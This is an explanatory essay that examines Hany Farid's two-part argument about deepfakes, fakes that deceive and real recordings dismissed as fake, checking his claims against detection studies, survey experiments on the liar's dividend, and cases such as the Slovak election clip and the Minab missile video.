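# Hany Farid on deepfakes, the liar's dividend and the erosion of shared reality

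## Hany Farid and his two-part argument about deepfakes

Hany Farid is an Egyptian-American computer scientist who studies how to tell authentic photographs, recordings and videos from altered or artificial ones. Journalists, governments, human rights groups and police forces send him material they cannot verify themselves. He is also a prominent public commentator on deepfakes, which are images, audio clips or videos made or altered with machine learning, often to show a person saying or doing something they never did.

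Farid argues that deepfakes do harm in two ways. They deceive people, and they let anyone with something to hide claim that a real recording is fake. Together, he says, these harms threaten a society's shared reality, the basic facts that people agree on even when they disagree about what to do.

### From film negatives to generated video

Farid finished his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 1997 and spent the next two years in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. He taught at Dartmouth College from 1999 to 2019, moved to the University of California, Berkeley, for seven years, and returned to Dartmouth in 2026, according to Dartmouth's directory page *Hany Farid* (2013, updated July 2026).

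Farid's interest in fakes began by accident. In a September 2024 talk, available as California magazine's *Deepfakes with Hany Farid*, he recalled waiting in a library queue in 1997 and picking a book off the returns cart. It was the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what evidence American federal courts admit, and he opened it at a passage on photographs. As he remembers it, the text accepted film negatives and prints, then added that courts would treat the new digital format the same way. Farid thought this was "really dumb", because digital images are so easy to change. He began to wonder how anyone would show in court that a digital image was what the party offering it said it was.

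Farid found a first answer a couple of years later, when he pasted a tennis partner's face into a photograph of the champion Andre Agassi as a joke. He had to enlarge the head slightly to make it fit. Software enlarges a picture by calculating new pixels from the existing ones around them, and Farid realised that this would leave a trace he could measure. Digital forensics is the analysis of digital files for measurable traces like this one, which show where a file came from and whether someone altered or generated it.

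Some of these traces come from the camera. Each sensor records a little too much light at some pixels and too little at others, in a pattern unique to that device, so an examiner can link a photograph to the camera that took it. A generated image never passed through a sensor, and its patterns are quite different. Other traces come from physics and geometry. Longreads (2026), summarising a profile in the journal *Science*, dates Farid's turn to physics to a forgery from the 2004 presidential election that placed the candidate John Kerry next to the actress Jane Fonda. Farid says the approach still works on generated images because a generator imitates the statistics of pictures without modelling lights or three-dimensional space. The shadows and reflections in its images can be physically impossible in ways that a viewer does not notice. Almost every method soon stops working, though, and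 Farid told the 2024 audience that a technique lasts a couple of years if he is lucky.

He is also known for PhotoDNA, which he and a team at Microsoft built to find images of child sexual abuse. It computes a fingerprint, called a hash, of each known image and checks new uploads for matches. Every serious internet platform now uses it, according to Maiberg (2026), in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)*. The method suits material that circulates repeatedly. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid concedes that it cannot keep up with generated images, because after the system blocks one image, a user can make a hundred new ones in half a minute.

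### A commercial interest

Farid also has money at stake. He co-founded GetReal, a company that sells deepfake detection to businesses, governments and media organisations, and he is its chief science officer. GetReal started in 2022 by analysing files and has since added a product that checks audio and video during live Zoom, Teams and WebEx calls. In March 2025 GetReal Security (2025) announced that it had raised $17.5 million from backers including Cisco, Capital One and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. Farid joined the board at the same time. Since 2023 he has also been a paid adviser to the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes signed records of how a media file was made.

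Farid's post at GetReal matters because demand for the company's products grows with public alarm about deepfakes, and reporters ask him, among others, how alarmed to be. In a GetReal product announcement, he calls the threat "more than one expert can handle alone" and presents the company's tools as the response. Interviewers do not always disclose the connection. WBUR (2025) and Science Friday mentioned his company post when they introduced him, but the host of the 2024 talk listed only his university positions.

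None of this makes him wrong, and some of what he says would do little to help sales. He has described his work as a "postmortem", because millions of people have usually seen a clip before he examines it, though that is also an argument for a product that works during a live call. But his estimates of scale need checking by people without a commercial interest. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, from October 2026, reports his estimate that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, which is too large a claim to rely on without an independent count.

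### The liar's dividend

The second half of Farid's argument uses the liar's dividend, an idea that two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, named. Their paper *Deep Fakes*, posted in July 2018 and published in the *California Law Review* in October 2019, describes it as the benefit a person gains by calling a true report or an authentic recording fake, once the public knows that fakes are easy to make. Farid later worked with Citron on early versions of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without the subject's consent.

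Most of the paper concerns fakes that persuade people of things that never happened. Near the end of their survey of harms, Chesney and Citron turn to false denials, which they think deepfakes can help in two ways. An accused person might produce a fabricated recording that contradicts the accusation. Chesney and Citron consider this risky for the liar, though less so where the press is not involved and nobody on the other side can expose the forgery. The accused can also simply claim that the genuine recording is a deepfake, and an audience that has learned to doubt video is receptive to that claim.

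The liar's dividend therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes". Every news report about convincing fakes makes the next false denial a little more plausible. This is awkward for people whose work includes warning the public, as Farid's does. He tells Scientific American that awareness reduces the harm from voice-cloning scams. That seems right for scams, but the same awareness also helps liars dismiss real recordings as fake.

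Chesney and Citron add two reasons to expect the tactic to work. Trust in news organisations was already falling, and politicians had found that they could use "fake news" in place of an argument, so "deep-fake news" would be a small extension. People also tend to accept information that pleases them and ignore what contradicts their beliefs, and the existence of deepfakes gives them an excuse to reject an unwelcome recording. Chesney and Citron's largest claim is that if truth becomes a matter of opinion, power goes to those whose opinions are most prominent, and authoritarian leaders benefit.

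All of this was a forecast. The passage describes a hypothetical accusation backed by genuine video, and it does not measure how often such denials succeed or whom they convince.

### The argument step by step

Farid's own version starts earlier, with the tools, and ends later, with the state of society. He gave its opening steps in an interview for the science programme NOVA, GBH's *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*, where he called them creation, distribution and amplification. The rest appears most fully in the 2024 talk. In order, the argument runs:

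1. **Anyone can now create fakes.** Stalin's retouchers needed a darkroom and great skill; a user today types a sentence. In 2024 Farid said that cloning a voice had taken eight hours of recordings two years before and now took 20 seconds of audio and a $5 monthly subscription. By spring 2026, in a lecture excerpted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026), his figure was ten seconds.
2. **Social media distributes them.** Anybody can publish to the whole world, and no editor stands in the way. Farid told Knowable Magazine in 2020 that without this delivery mechanism deepfakes would not be a threat worth worrying about.
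3. **Polarised users amplify them.** People like and reshare whatever fits the view of the world they already hold.
4. **Some people believe the fakes.** They lose money, panic, or change their minds about a candidate.
5. **Other people deny real recordings.** Politicians and police officers, among others, can answer genuine evidence by calling it fake.
6. **Agreement on facts weakens.** Citizens who cannot agree on what happened cannot settle what to do about it.

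Farid builds fakes in order to study them, which gives him authority on the technology used to create and distribute them. His claims about amplification, denial and the loss of agreement are about people, on whom a computer scientist has no special expertise. Those claims need evidence from surveys, experiments and political research.

Belief in fakes is relevant to both parts of Farid's argument. His perception studies test whether people can tell a generated face or voice from a real one, but a viewer may fail that test and still disbelieve a clip because of who posted it. People also believe crude fakes. Chesney and Citron open their paper with a doctored image of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, that showed her ripping up the American Constitution. In the original, she was tearing a shooting target. The fake was poorly made, the original was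 easy to find, and journalists quickly debunked the fake, yet Chesney and Citron say many people believed it.

Farid's argument about denial does not depend on his argument about deception. A politician can dismiss an authentic video as fake even if no deepfake has ever fooled a voter, provided the audience thinks that convincing deepfakes exist. Evidence that fakes rarely change anyone's mind would therefore weaken only his point about deception.

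The final step is the hardest to establish. In the 2024 talk Farid supported it with figures on conspiracy theories: 20% of Americans believe that Bill Gates created COVID to plant tracking devices in them, roughly 30% think climate change is a hoax, and half of Republicans believe that Donald Trump won the 2020 election. He said that older theories, such as that the Earth is flat or that Elvis is alive, drew between 4% and 9%. If the figures are right, they are evidence that many people reject well-established facts, but not that deepfakes are the reason, since all three beliefs took hold before cheap and convincing generated video existed. Farid partly concedes this, saying in the same talk that the trouble is "not fundamentally just a generative AI problem" but a social media problem.

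Farid rejects both the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's camp, which fears that AI will kill everyone, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's camp, which dismisses the current wave as hype. He expects AI to bring large changes, and he is frightened by companies that pursue profit with it while no regulator restrains them.

### How his view has changed

Farid was already concerned about denial in 2020. In his interview with Knowable Magazine that year, he described several deceptions, including a fake video of a candidate on the eve of an election and a fake Jeff Bezos announcing bad results at Amazon. The article then turns to what he called a "terrifying landscape" in which wrongdoers could dismiss body-camera footage, CCTV tapes and photographs of atrocities. The order of the examples may be the journalist's, but general doubt reaches further than a fake video of Bezos because it affects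 every recording, not just what people believe about Amazon.

By September 2024 he was using stronger language. After describing how Trump had dismissed photographs of a rival's crowds, he called the loss of a shared sense of reality "an existential threat to our society". In the NOVA interview, given after the Texas floods of July 2025, he stressed fabrication rather than denial, saying reality was "up in the air" because he could create whatever version of it he wanted.

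His confidence in looking and listening has changed more. In 2024 he was already telling audiences not to rely on visible flaws, since any tip he gave them would be out of date in three weeks. He had used such a flaw himself in 2023, on a video call with Barack Obama. He suspected an impostor for about ten minutes and relaxed only when Obama's hand passed in front of his face, which deepfakes of the time handled badly. Then, on the way to the NOVA interview, he played three clips of his own voice, one of them a clone, and was not certain which one was fake. He later identified it from a difference in the background echo.

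Farid went further in a *New York Times* profile published in June 2026. beSpacific's *The World's Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes* reproduces the profile's opening, which reports that he had stopped trusting his eyes over the previous six months and was failing his own tests. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. In another extract, reproduced in The Orcasonian's *In the age of A.I., Hany Farid is struggling*, he predicts that "within a year or two, our whole visual system will be utterly useless". He discussed the admission on public radio the following month, in WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

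The admission is about unaided eyes, not digital forensics. Farid's software can, for example, sometimes detect the faint changes in skin colour that come with each heartbeat, which a generated face lacks. He has, if anything, grown more hopeful about what such tools can achieve. Chesney and Citron quoted him as saying that a technology able to "conclusively tell a real from a fake" was decades away. In the 2026 profile, he was confident he could solve almost any case, given time.

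Farid thinks he has too little time. He told his Berkeley students that spring that an average social media post has a half-life of less than 90 seconds, and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over". This also helps anyone who calls a real video fake, because the doubt needs to last only until attention moves on. That person can now also quote Farid, the field's best-known expert, on how little anyone can learn by looking. When a student asked whether there was a solution in the near future "or are we just screwed", Farid answered, "We're pretty screwed," though according to the profile he still believed that solutions existed.

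## Fakes that deceive: what people can detect and how fast fakes spread

Farid bases his claim about deception partly on experiments, some of them his own, in which people label items as real or generated. Summarising the results in his GBH interview, he said that people do no better than a coin toss on images, score about 65% on voices and do "a little bit better" on video, and that all three scores are heading towards chance. The published work supports most of this, but with qualifications that he tends to omit when he speaks.

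### Faces and photographs

The image result comes from a 2022 study by the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and Farid. They matched 400 photographs of real faces with 400 synthetic ones. One program generated the synthetic faces, adjusting them until a second program could no longer tell them from photographs. Scientific American reports that 315 people each judged 128 of the faces and were right 48.2% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Another 219 people first learned which flaws to look for and reached only 59%, according to The Decoder. A third group rated the synthetic faces slightly more trustworthy than the real ones.

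Those were all portraits from one kind of generator, and later results vary widely. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports 54% accuracy on portraits, and its participants needed more than ten seconds, on average, to do meaningfully better than guessing. Knowing the person may not help either. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion in their title, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. People did better in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), which reports 76% accuracy on generated images and 74% on photographs, using a wider range of pictures that included posed groups and full-length figures. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* also found that people could, to some extent, tell real faces from those made by a newer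 type of generator.

"At chance" therefore seems right for good portraits but too pessimistic for generated pictures in general. But the averages may overstate how well people detect fakes in practice, because a forger can post only the most convincing image. In the study with 76% accuracy, scores on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99%.

### Cloned voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) recorded 220 speakers and cloned their voices with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make a January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden. Three hundred listeners each judged about 40 clips, half of them cloned. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, an average of 64%.

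That matches the 65% Farid gave GBH, but in his September 2024 talk he had described the same result as "pretty close to chance". This understates how well the listeners did, since both scores were clearly above chance. He also told GBH that participants in his lab's studies know half the items are fake, but the listeners in this study did not know that.

A second experiment is more relevant to fraud, because someone who answers a call from what sounds like a distressed relative is wondering who is calling, and probably not whether the caller is human. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 other people and asked only whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. The median listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two similar-sounding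 strangers.

Most of the clips were short, about five seconds on average. Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions.

### Video

Farid gave no figure for video. The most useful comparison comes from Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, because they showed older and newer fakes to the same people. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips of someone speaking. The older fakes came from DeepSpeak, a collection that Farid helped to build. Volunteers correctly identified 69.8% of them and 72.8% of the real videos from the same collection, which fits his "a little bit better". The newer fakes came from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of these and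 76.0% of the matching real clips.

The 52.6% accuracy that Shykula and colleagues call barely above chance should be compared with 24%, not 50%. The volunteers labelled 24% of the genuine clips as fake, so they would label generated clips as fake equally often if the two looked exactly alike. The researchers make this point about one generator, LTX 2.3, when it animates a still from a real video. The volunteers recognised 25.2% of those clips as fake, which means they could not tell these clips from real footage. They recognised 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine as fake.

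Runway, which makes video generators, tested 1,043 people on five-second clips from its own Gen-4.5 model and reported 57.1% accuracy. It announced that over 90% of participants "could not reliably distinguish" the clips from real video. Runway benefits from that conclusion, and it set a strict threshold of at least 15 correct answers out of 20. Someone with a true accuracy of 65% would fall short about three times in four. A University of Florida study (2026) found that people classified its videos correctly about two-thirds of the time.

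Farid told GBH in 2025 that everything would be indistinguishable to the average person within one to two years. By September 2026 that was true of short silent clips from at least one generator, but plainly false of other generators. His prediction looks too sweeping, though fakes do seem to be getting harder to detect.

None of these scores directly measures how often people fall for fakes online. Participants in a detection study are looking for fakes, unlike most people scrolling through a feed. But the experiments remove helpful context, such as who posted a clip and whether the words sound like the speaker. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study of fabricated political speeches in which people scored 80% or more.

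### Can people learn to look?

Farid warns that tips for spotting fakes expire within three weeks and that people who go on using them gain false confidence. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) partly tested this warning in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to no lesson. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake.

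People recognised 61.3% of the fakes without a lesson, 68.8% after reading tips about common errors (such as merged fingers and impossible shadows), and 74.3% when the tips included example pictures. The other three lessons (a game of spotting errors, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work) made no significant difference.

Two weeks later, the group that had seen the example pictures scored 68.4%, compared with the untrained group's 63.5%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The sample had shrunk by then, so some benefit may have remained undetected.

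The effect on real images also matters, because a lesson that only makes people suspicious would help liars. Geissler and colleagues say their lessons preserved trust in real pictures, but accuracy on real images was 80.0% in the group with example pictures and 84.0% in the untrained group. The test for "no meaningful harm" was inconclusive, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to nine points, so the study's failure to find harm does not rule it out.

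Farid's advice is partly consistent with these results. Three weeks is surely an exaggeration, because old and clumsy fakes keep circulating and simple tips catch some of them. The trial's fakes included viral images and pictures from DALL-E 3, a generator from 2023, so we can't tell from the results whether the tips would work on the best current images. Farid was already saying in 2024 that generators had basically solved the problem of drawing hands, the subject of the first tip. As for false confidence, trained participants felt slightly surer of themselves, but the difference was not significant.

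### Why analysis can succeed where eyes fail

Forensic software measures things that people don't see or don't check, such as the fixed noise pattern a camera leaves in its photographs. An examiner averages many photographs from the same camera to blur away the scenes and isolate the pattern, then tests whether a disputed photograph contains it.

An examiner can check a suspect image by drawing lines through its shadows and reflections. Light travels in straight lines, so a line drawn from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it leads back to the light source. In a photograph with a single light, all such lines should meet at one point. Lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror should also converge.

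To find a pulse, the software averages the colour of a patch of skin in each video frame and looks for a regular change at the rate of a heartbeat.

There is independent evidence that machines and people pick up different traces. The LTX clips that completely fooled the volunteers in Shykula and colleagues' study were among the easier ones for automatic detectors to catch. Three detectors scored between 79.5% and 83.8% on them. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%.

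In the same paper, Shykula and colleagues also tested nine detectors, all trained on a collection of manipulated faces from 2019. One that scored 94.3% on an older set of fakes scored 49.8% on the new ones, where the best detector scored 69.7%. After retraining on clips from a single recent generator, the best detector reached at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators, but only about 70% on the fourth. Much of the failure therefore came from old training data, and newer data only partly fixed it. The University of Florida researchers also found that detection programs performed at chance on videos that people judged fairly well.

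These detectors learn cues from examples, unlike Farid's tests of noise, light and blood flow, so their failure doesn't directly discredit his methods. But he expects his methods to work for only a couple of years, because generators train on ever more data, their algorithms improve, and large open-source communities keep refining them. WBUR reported in July 2026 that deepfakes were evading tools he had created.

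Farid still doubts that generators will defeat all analysis, and he gave two reasons in the California magazine talk. Video has some 30 frames a second plus a soundtrack, and a forger has to get all of it right. The big AI companies also have little incentive to make fakes that survive forensic scrutiny, since their customers only need something that looks good. The second reason doesn't apply to governments, and he said he would be surprised if hostile states had not built their own generators.

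### Ninety seconds and twenty minutes

Even a reliable method may be too slow, Farid argues in the UCLA Faculty Association excerpt. He says that an average post has a half-life of under 90 seconds, meaning it gets half of all the attention it will ever get in that time, and that after about 20 minutes it is too late. If the remaining attention halved every 90 seconds, only about one ten-thousandth of the total would be left after 20 minutes.

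The argument's weak point is that it relies on the average post, which hardly anyone sees. The fakes worth worrying about are the exceptions that people keep resharing, sometimes for days, so a correction on the second day can still reach many viewers before the fake does. The argument is strongest where people act immediately, as when traders sell shares or an employee sends money to a fraudster.

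Farid advises everyone else to be patient. "The faster you get your information, the less accurate it is," he told PBS, adding that he would rather wait until the next morning than be misled. He admitted this would take a massive cultural change.

### Three examples checked

**The Pentagon image.** In May 2023 an account posing as a Bloomberg news feed posted a generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. Farid says the stock market lost half a trillion dollars in two minutes, a figure he was still using in his spring 2026 lecture. News outlets reported at the time that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by no more than about 0.3%. Those companies were then worth roughly $35 trillion in total, so the loss was at most about $105 billion. A $500 billion loss would have required a fall of about 1.4%.

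Farid's figure is therefore nearly five times too high, and prices recovered within minutes. The episode supports his point about speed. CNN called him about the picture, and the panic was over by the time he got back to his office to examine it. But a denial from the local fire department ended the panic, and no forensic analysis was needed.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Farid says the pro-NATO candidate was four points ahead before the fake and lost by four, "an eight point swing".

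The claim is nearly right about the result, since Robert Fico's party Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about five points, 22.9% to 18.0%. But it is wrong about the polls. The final polls had the parties close together, and several had Smer in front. Exit polls put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, even though those voters had cast their ballots after the clip came out. This suggests that pollsters were undercounting Smer's supporters, which would explain much of the apparent swing even if the deepfake had no effect.

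Farid also says nobody could correct the record, because Slovak law imposes a silence before elections. The silence hampered the response, but Šimečka and the journalist's newspaper immediately denounced the clip as fake. In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik found no good basis for the claim that the clip decided the election. They put more weight on Slovak voters' existing distrust of institutions and on politicians who had spread pro-Russian disinformation for years. The clip may have changed some votes, but nobody has measured how many.

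During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iranian missiles hit Israeli cities and killed civilians. AI-generated videos also showed destruction that had not happened, including wrecked Israeli aircraft, and fake pictures showed downed F-35 fighters when no loss of one had been confirmed. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found that the three most viewed fakes had more than 100 million views in total. Farid's company traced several videos to Google's Veo 3. He pointed out that the clips were eight seconds long or made up of eight-second pieces, which was the generator's limit at the time. He warns people that tips like this soon go out of date.

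One fake from that war depicted a real event. Israel bombed Tehran's Evin prison on 23 June, and a video that appeared to show its gate exploding spread almost immediately. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later concluded that the video was AI-generated and part of a coordinated influence campaign.

Farid told his students that by the time the 2026 war started, short generated footage was essentially indistinguishable from real video. His claim is consistent with the results for the best generators in the *DF26* experiment, but it doesn't show how much fabricated footage people saw or believed. There was also authentic video of attacks in the war, including footage that Iran released after a missile strike on an elementary school.

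### Is half of it fake?

CBS News reported Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake. Checking it would require defining "fake", drawing a sample weighted by views and testing each item. The result could change enormously with the definition, which might include obviously generated cartoons that deceive nobody or exclude authentic videos with false captions that may deceive millions.

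The nearest published count comes from Graphite, a marketing firm, which estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language web articles. That estimate covers articles published rather than read, and Graphite found that few of the AI-written ones ranked in Google's search results. AI-written articles can also be accurate. Farid's experience is a poor guide because people send him files they already suspect, so his estimate is best treated as an impression.

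### How much do fakes add?

Even if Farid is right that people often can't spot a fake, fakes may not change what they believe. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier make the strongest case for doubt in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), arguing that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful before generative AI, but most people saw few of them, and a small minority who were looking for such material consumed most of it. More fakes would therefore mostly compete for the same audience. Making fakes more realistic would also have little effect, since a real photograph with a misleading caption can already mislead people.

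In *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. Half of the 78 examples had no deceptive intent; some campaigns used AI to translate speeches. For the deceptive ones, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

Some of Farid's examples fit this explanation. The Pentagon picture gained credibility from an account that looked like a news agency's, and the Slovak recording reached voters who already distrusted the people in it.

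Farid's answer is that eight billion people can now make fakes, and any of them can "carpet bomb the internet" with the results. When his interviewer asked in 2024 why there had not been more deepfakes in that year's American campaign, he replied that he had seen plenty. He was also worried about "down-ticket" races, the contests for lesser offices. This is a prediction, but a reasonable one, because local candidates get less press coverage and a fake about one of them may go unanswered.

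Farid's point about scale doesn't by itself defeat the argument about demand, because if people have a fixed appetite for false political stories, most of a thousandfold increase will go unread. His point about access is stronger, particularly outside politics. In 2024 an employee in Hong Kong sent $25 million to criminals after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Farid also notes that a single photograph is now enough to put a private person into a sexual video. These victims weren't looking for the fakes, and the harm doesn't depend on changing public opinion. The critics' case is about political misinformation, so it doesn't refute this part of his argument.

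On politics, the critics currently have the better evidence, but both papers predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026, and the quality of a fake may matter more than they suggest. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) used 2023 tools to make deepfakes of an educational video about viruses. They showed people either the original or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Visible flaws in the deepfakes made viewers rate the message as less credible. If such flaws were keeping people from believing fakes, the newest generators have removed some of that protection, but nobody has yet shown how much difference this makes to voters.

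## Real recordings dismissed as fake in politics and war

A person can call a recording fake without proving it, while anyone who relies on the recording may need to show who made it, where and when, and that nobody altered it afterwards. The denial works if enough of the audience stays unsure. Farid told the Associated Press, in an article that Sentinel Colorado carried, that he had always thought such denials were a larger problem than the fakes themselves, because once anything can be fake, "nothing has to be real".

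Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, distinguish two ways a false denial might protect a politician. One way is to create uncertainty by suggesting that there is so much misinformation that nobody can know what is true. When reporters asked Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, about photographs of police violence in Catalonia in 2017, he answered that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that everyone should be patient. The other way is to rally supporters by blaming the story on enemies. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real, and said his opponents had released them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

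Both men spoke in 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes, so the tactic is older than the technology. Farid must therefore be claiming that deepfakes make the tactic more effective.

### Three cases involving Donald Trump

In October 2016 *The Washington Post* published a 2005 recording from the television programme *Access Hollywood*, in which Trump boasted of grabbing women without their consent. He apologised. Farid argues in the Associated Press article that a politician a decade or two ago could not simply have called such a tape a deepfake.

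Trump did later question the tape in private. *The New York Times* reported in November 2017 that he had suggested to a senator and an adviser that it was not authentic. In public he stood by his admission. Questioned under oath in 2022 in a lawsuit brought by the writer E. Jean Carroll, he defended the remark as historically true of stars and did not dispute the recording. So the temptation to deny the tape existed before deepfakes were convincing, but he had already apologised on camera and would have had to explain the apology if he denied the tape publicly.

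In the second case, from August 2024, a photograph showed a large crowd near Kamala Harris's plane at a rally at Detroit's airport. Harris was then the Democratic candidate for president. Trump wrote on his platform, Truth Social, that nobody had been there and that she had "A.I.'d" the picture. He argued that the plane's shiny surface reflected no crowd, and said Harris should be disqualified for election interference. Farid ran the photograph through two programs trained to recognise generated images and found no evidence that AI had made it. The crowd could also be confirmed without his analysis, because thousands of people had attended and reporters and other cameras had recorded it.

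Trump had less to gain from the third denial. In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing a black bag and a long white object from an upstairs window of the White House. The press office told reporters that a contractor had been doing routine maintenance. Hours later Trump said the video had "got to be fake" because the windows were sealed and weighed about 600 pounds each (Newsday, 2025). Farid found none of the digital watermarks that some AI generators insert. He also found that the shadows, including the falling bag's, were physically consistent and that the flags moved naturally. The White House did not explain why its two accounts differed.

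The official explanation was harmless, so the denial protected Trump from very little. Commentators remember the episode for what he said next: "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." He may have been joking, but the remark accurately describes the liar's dividend, and he is in a position to benefit from it. On the same day, Venezuela's communications minister said that an American video of a deadly strike on a speedboat was very likely AI-generated, citing its "almost cartoonish animation".

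In each of these cases, it is fairly clear what the recording showed and who disputed it, but we can't tell from them how many people the denials persuaded.

### Do false denials work?

Schiff and colleagues tried to measure this in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read or watched a true story about one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something offensive or embarrassing. The researchers then showed most participants a response they had invented for the politician and explained the deception at the end.

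| Study | Fieldwork | Participants | Form of the story | Responses compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Uncertainty claim, rallying claim, silence |
| 2 | April 2021 | 2,518 | Text | As in study 1, plus an uncertainty claim followed by a fact-check |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Uncertainty claim, simple denial, apology |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | As in study 1 |
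| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | As in study 1, with a clearer question about belief |

The support score combined participants' willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. When the story was in writing, the uncertainty claim raised support by an average of 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the rallying claim raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and researchers in this field call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium. In the first study, 44% of participants opposed the politician when the politician stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician claimed the story was misinformation. The rallying claim raised support even among the opposing party, by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 among the politician's own party.

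The claims worked in one of four tests against video, compared with seven of eight against text. In study 1, neither claim significantly raised support for a politician whom participants had watched making the remark. In study 4, the uncertainty claim again had no significant effect, but the rallying claim raised support by 0.14.

The denials did not reduce general trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after an uncertainty claim than after an apology, though this may be because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. The evidence is less clear on whether people believed the denials. In study 5, 44% of participants thought the politician had really made the remark when there was no response, compared with about 35% after either claim. Earlier studies asked a vaguer question and found no significant change.

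Schiff and colleagues also report that a fact-check removed the benefit, which is encouraging but limited evidence. In that test, the uncertainty claim had gained the politician only 0.08 standard deviations, a borderline result, so there was little to remove. Participants also saw the correction straight after the lie, whereas many readers outside the study never see one.

Study 3 raises a different problem for Farid. The uncertainty claim did 0.10 standard deviations better than an apology, but not significantly better than a simple denial that never mentioned misinformation. Politicians could always say "I never said that". If claiming fakery adds little to such a denial, the new technology has given liars little they lacked before.

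### What this means for Farid's claim

With American audiences in 2021, a politician caught on video usually gained nothing by blaming AI. Claims of fakery reliably helped only against written reports, where there was no recording to dispute. This contradicts Farid's statement to the Associated Press that people can deny any reality because "all you have to say is, 'It's a deepfake.'"

But the fieldwork ended in November 2022, before good video generators were available to everyone. Williamson gives the same warning when summarizing the experiments in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. Schiff and colleagues had expected denials to be less effective against video because people think video is hard to fake. If that is the reason, denials should become more effective as the public learns about better generators.

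Study 4 offers a hint of this. Between the first study and the fourth, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and the rallying claim began to work against video. But Study 4 also took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was high, and recruited participants through a different company, so either difference could explain the change. Greater awareness also did not make the uncertainty claim more effective, although it should have helped that claim most.

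The comparison between text and video is also flawed because the politicians responded differently in each condition. In the text condition they denied the story, while in the video condition they alleged that someone had made a deepfake, a more specific and perhaps less plausible claim. The experiments left out still photographs and audio, so they provide little evidence about cases like the Harris crowd picture. Video probably protects the truth less well now than it did in 2021, but measuring the change would require a new experiment.

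### The missile video from Minab

On 28 February 2026, a strike destroyed much of a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities said it killed at least 175 people. Eight days later Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, published a seven-second video of a missile coming down beside the school. Eight munitions experts told *The Washington Post* that the missile appeared to be a Tomahawk. Among the countries fighting, only the United States was known to have Tomahawks. The Post's report appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Video appears to show U.S. Tomahawk hit naval base near Iranian school* (2026).

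People emailed Farid a video that appeared to show a missile strike and asked whether it was a hoax or a war crime. He had spent days looking at fabricated bombings and was nearly certain at first that this was another, according to the opening of the June 2026 *New York Times* profile, which the German technology site Golem.de carried. He then plotted the missile's path frame by frame and found that it was straight, which would be hard to fake with a moving camera. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, found no signs of AI either.

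Other people established where the video was filmed. The *Post* matched a clinic's sign and gate, and a small tower, to maps and satellite pictures. Bellingcat, a group of investigators who work from public sources, also compared the shadows with the time of the strikes (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026, *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school*). The video shows a missile hitting the naval base next to the school. It is a strong inference that the same attack hit the school.

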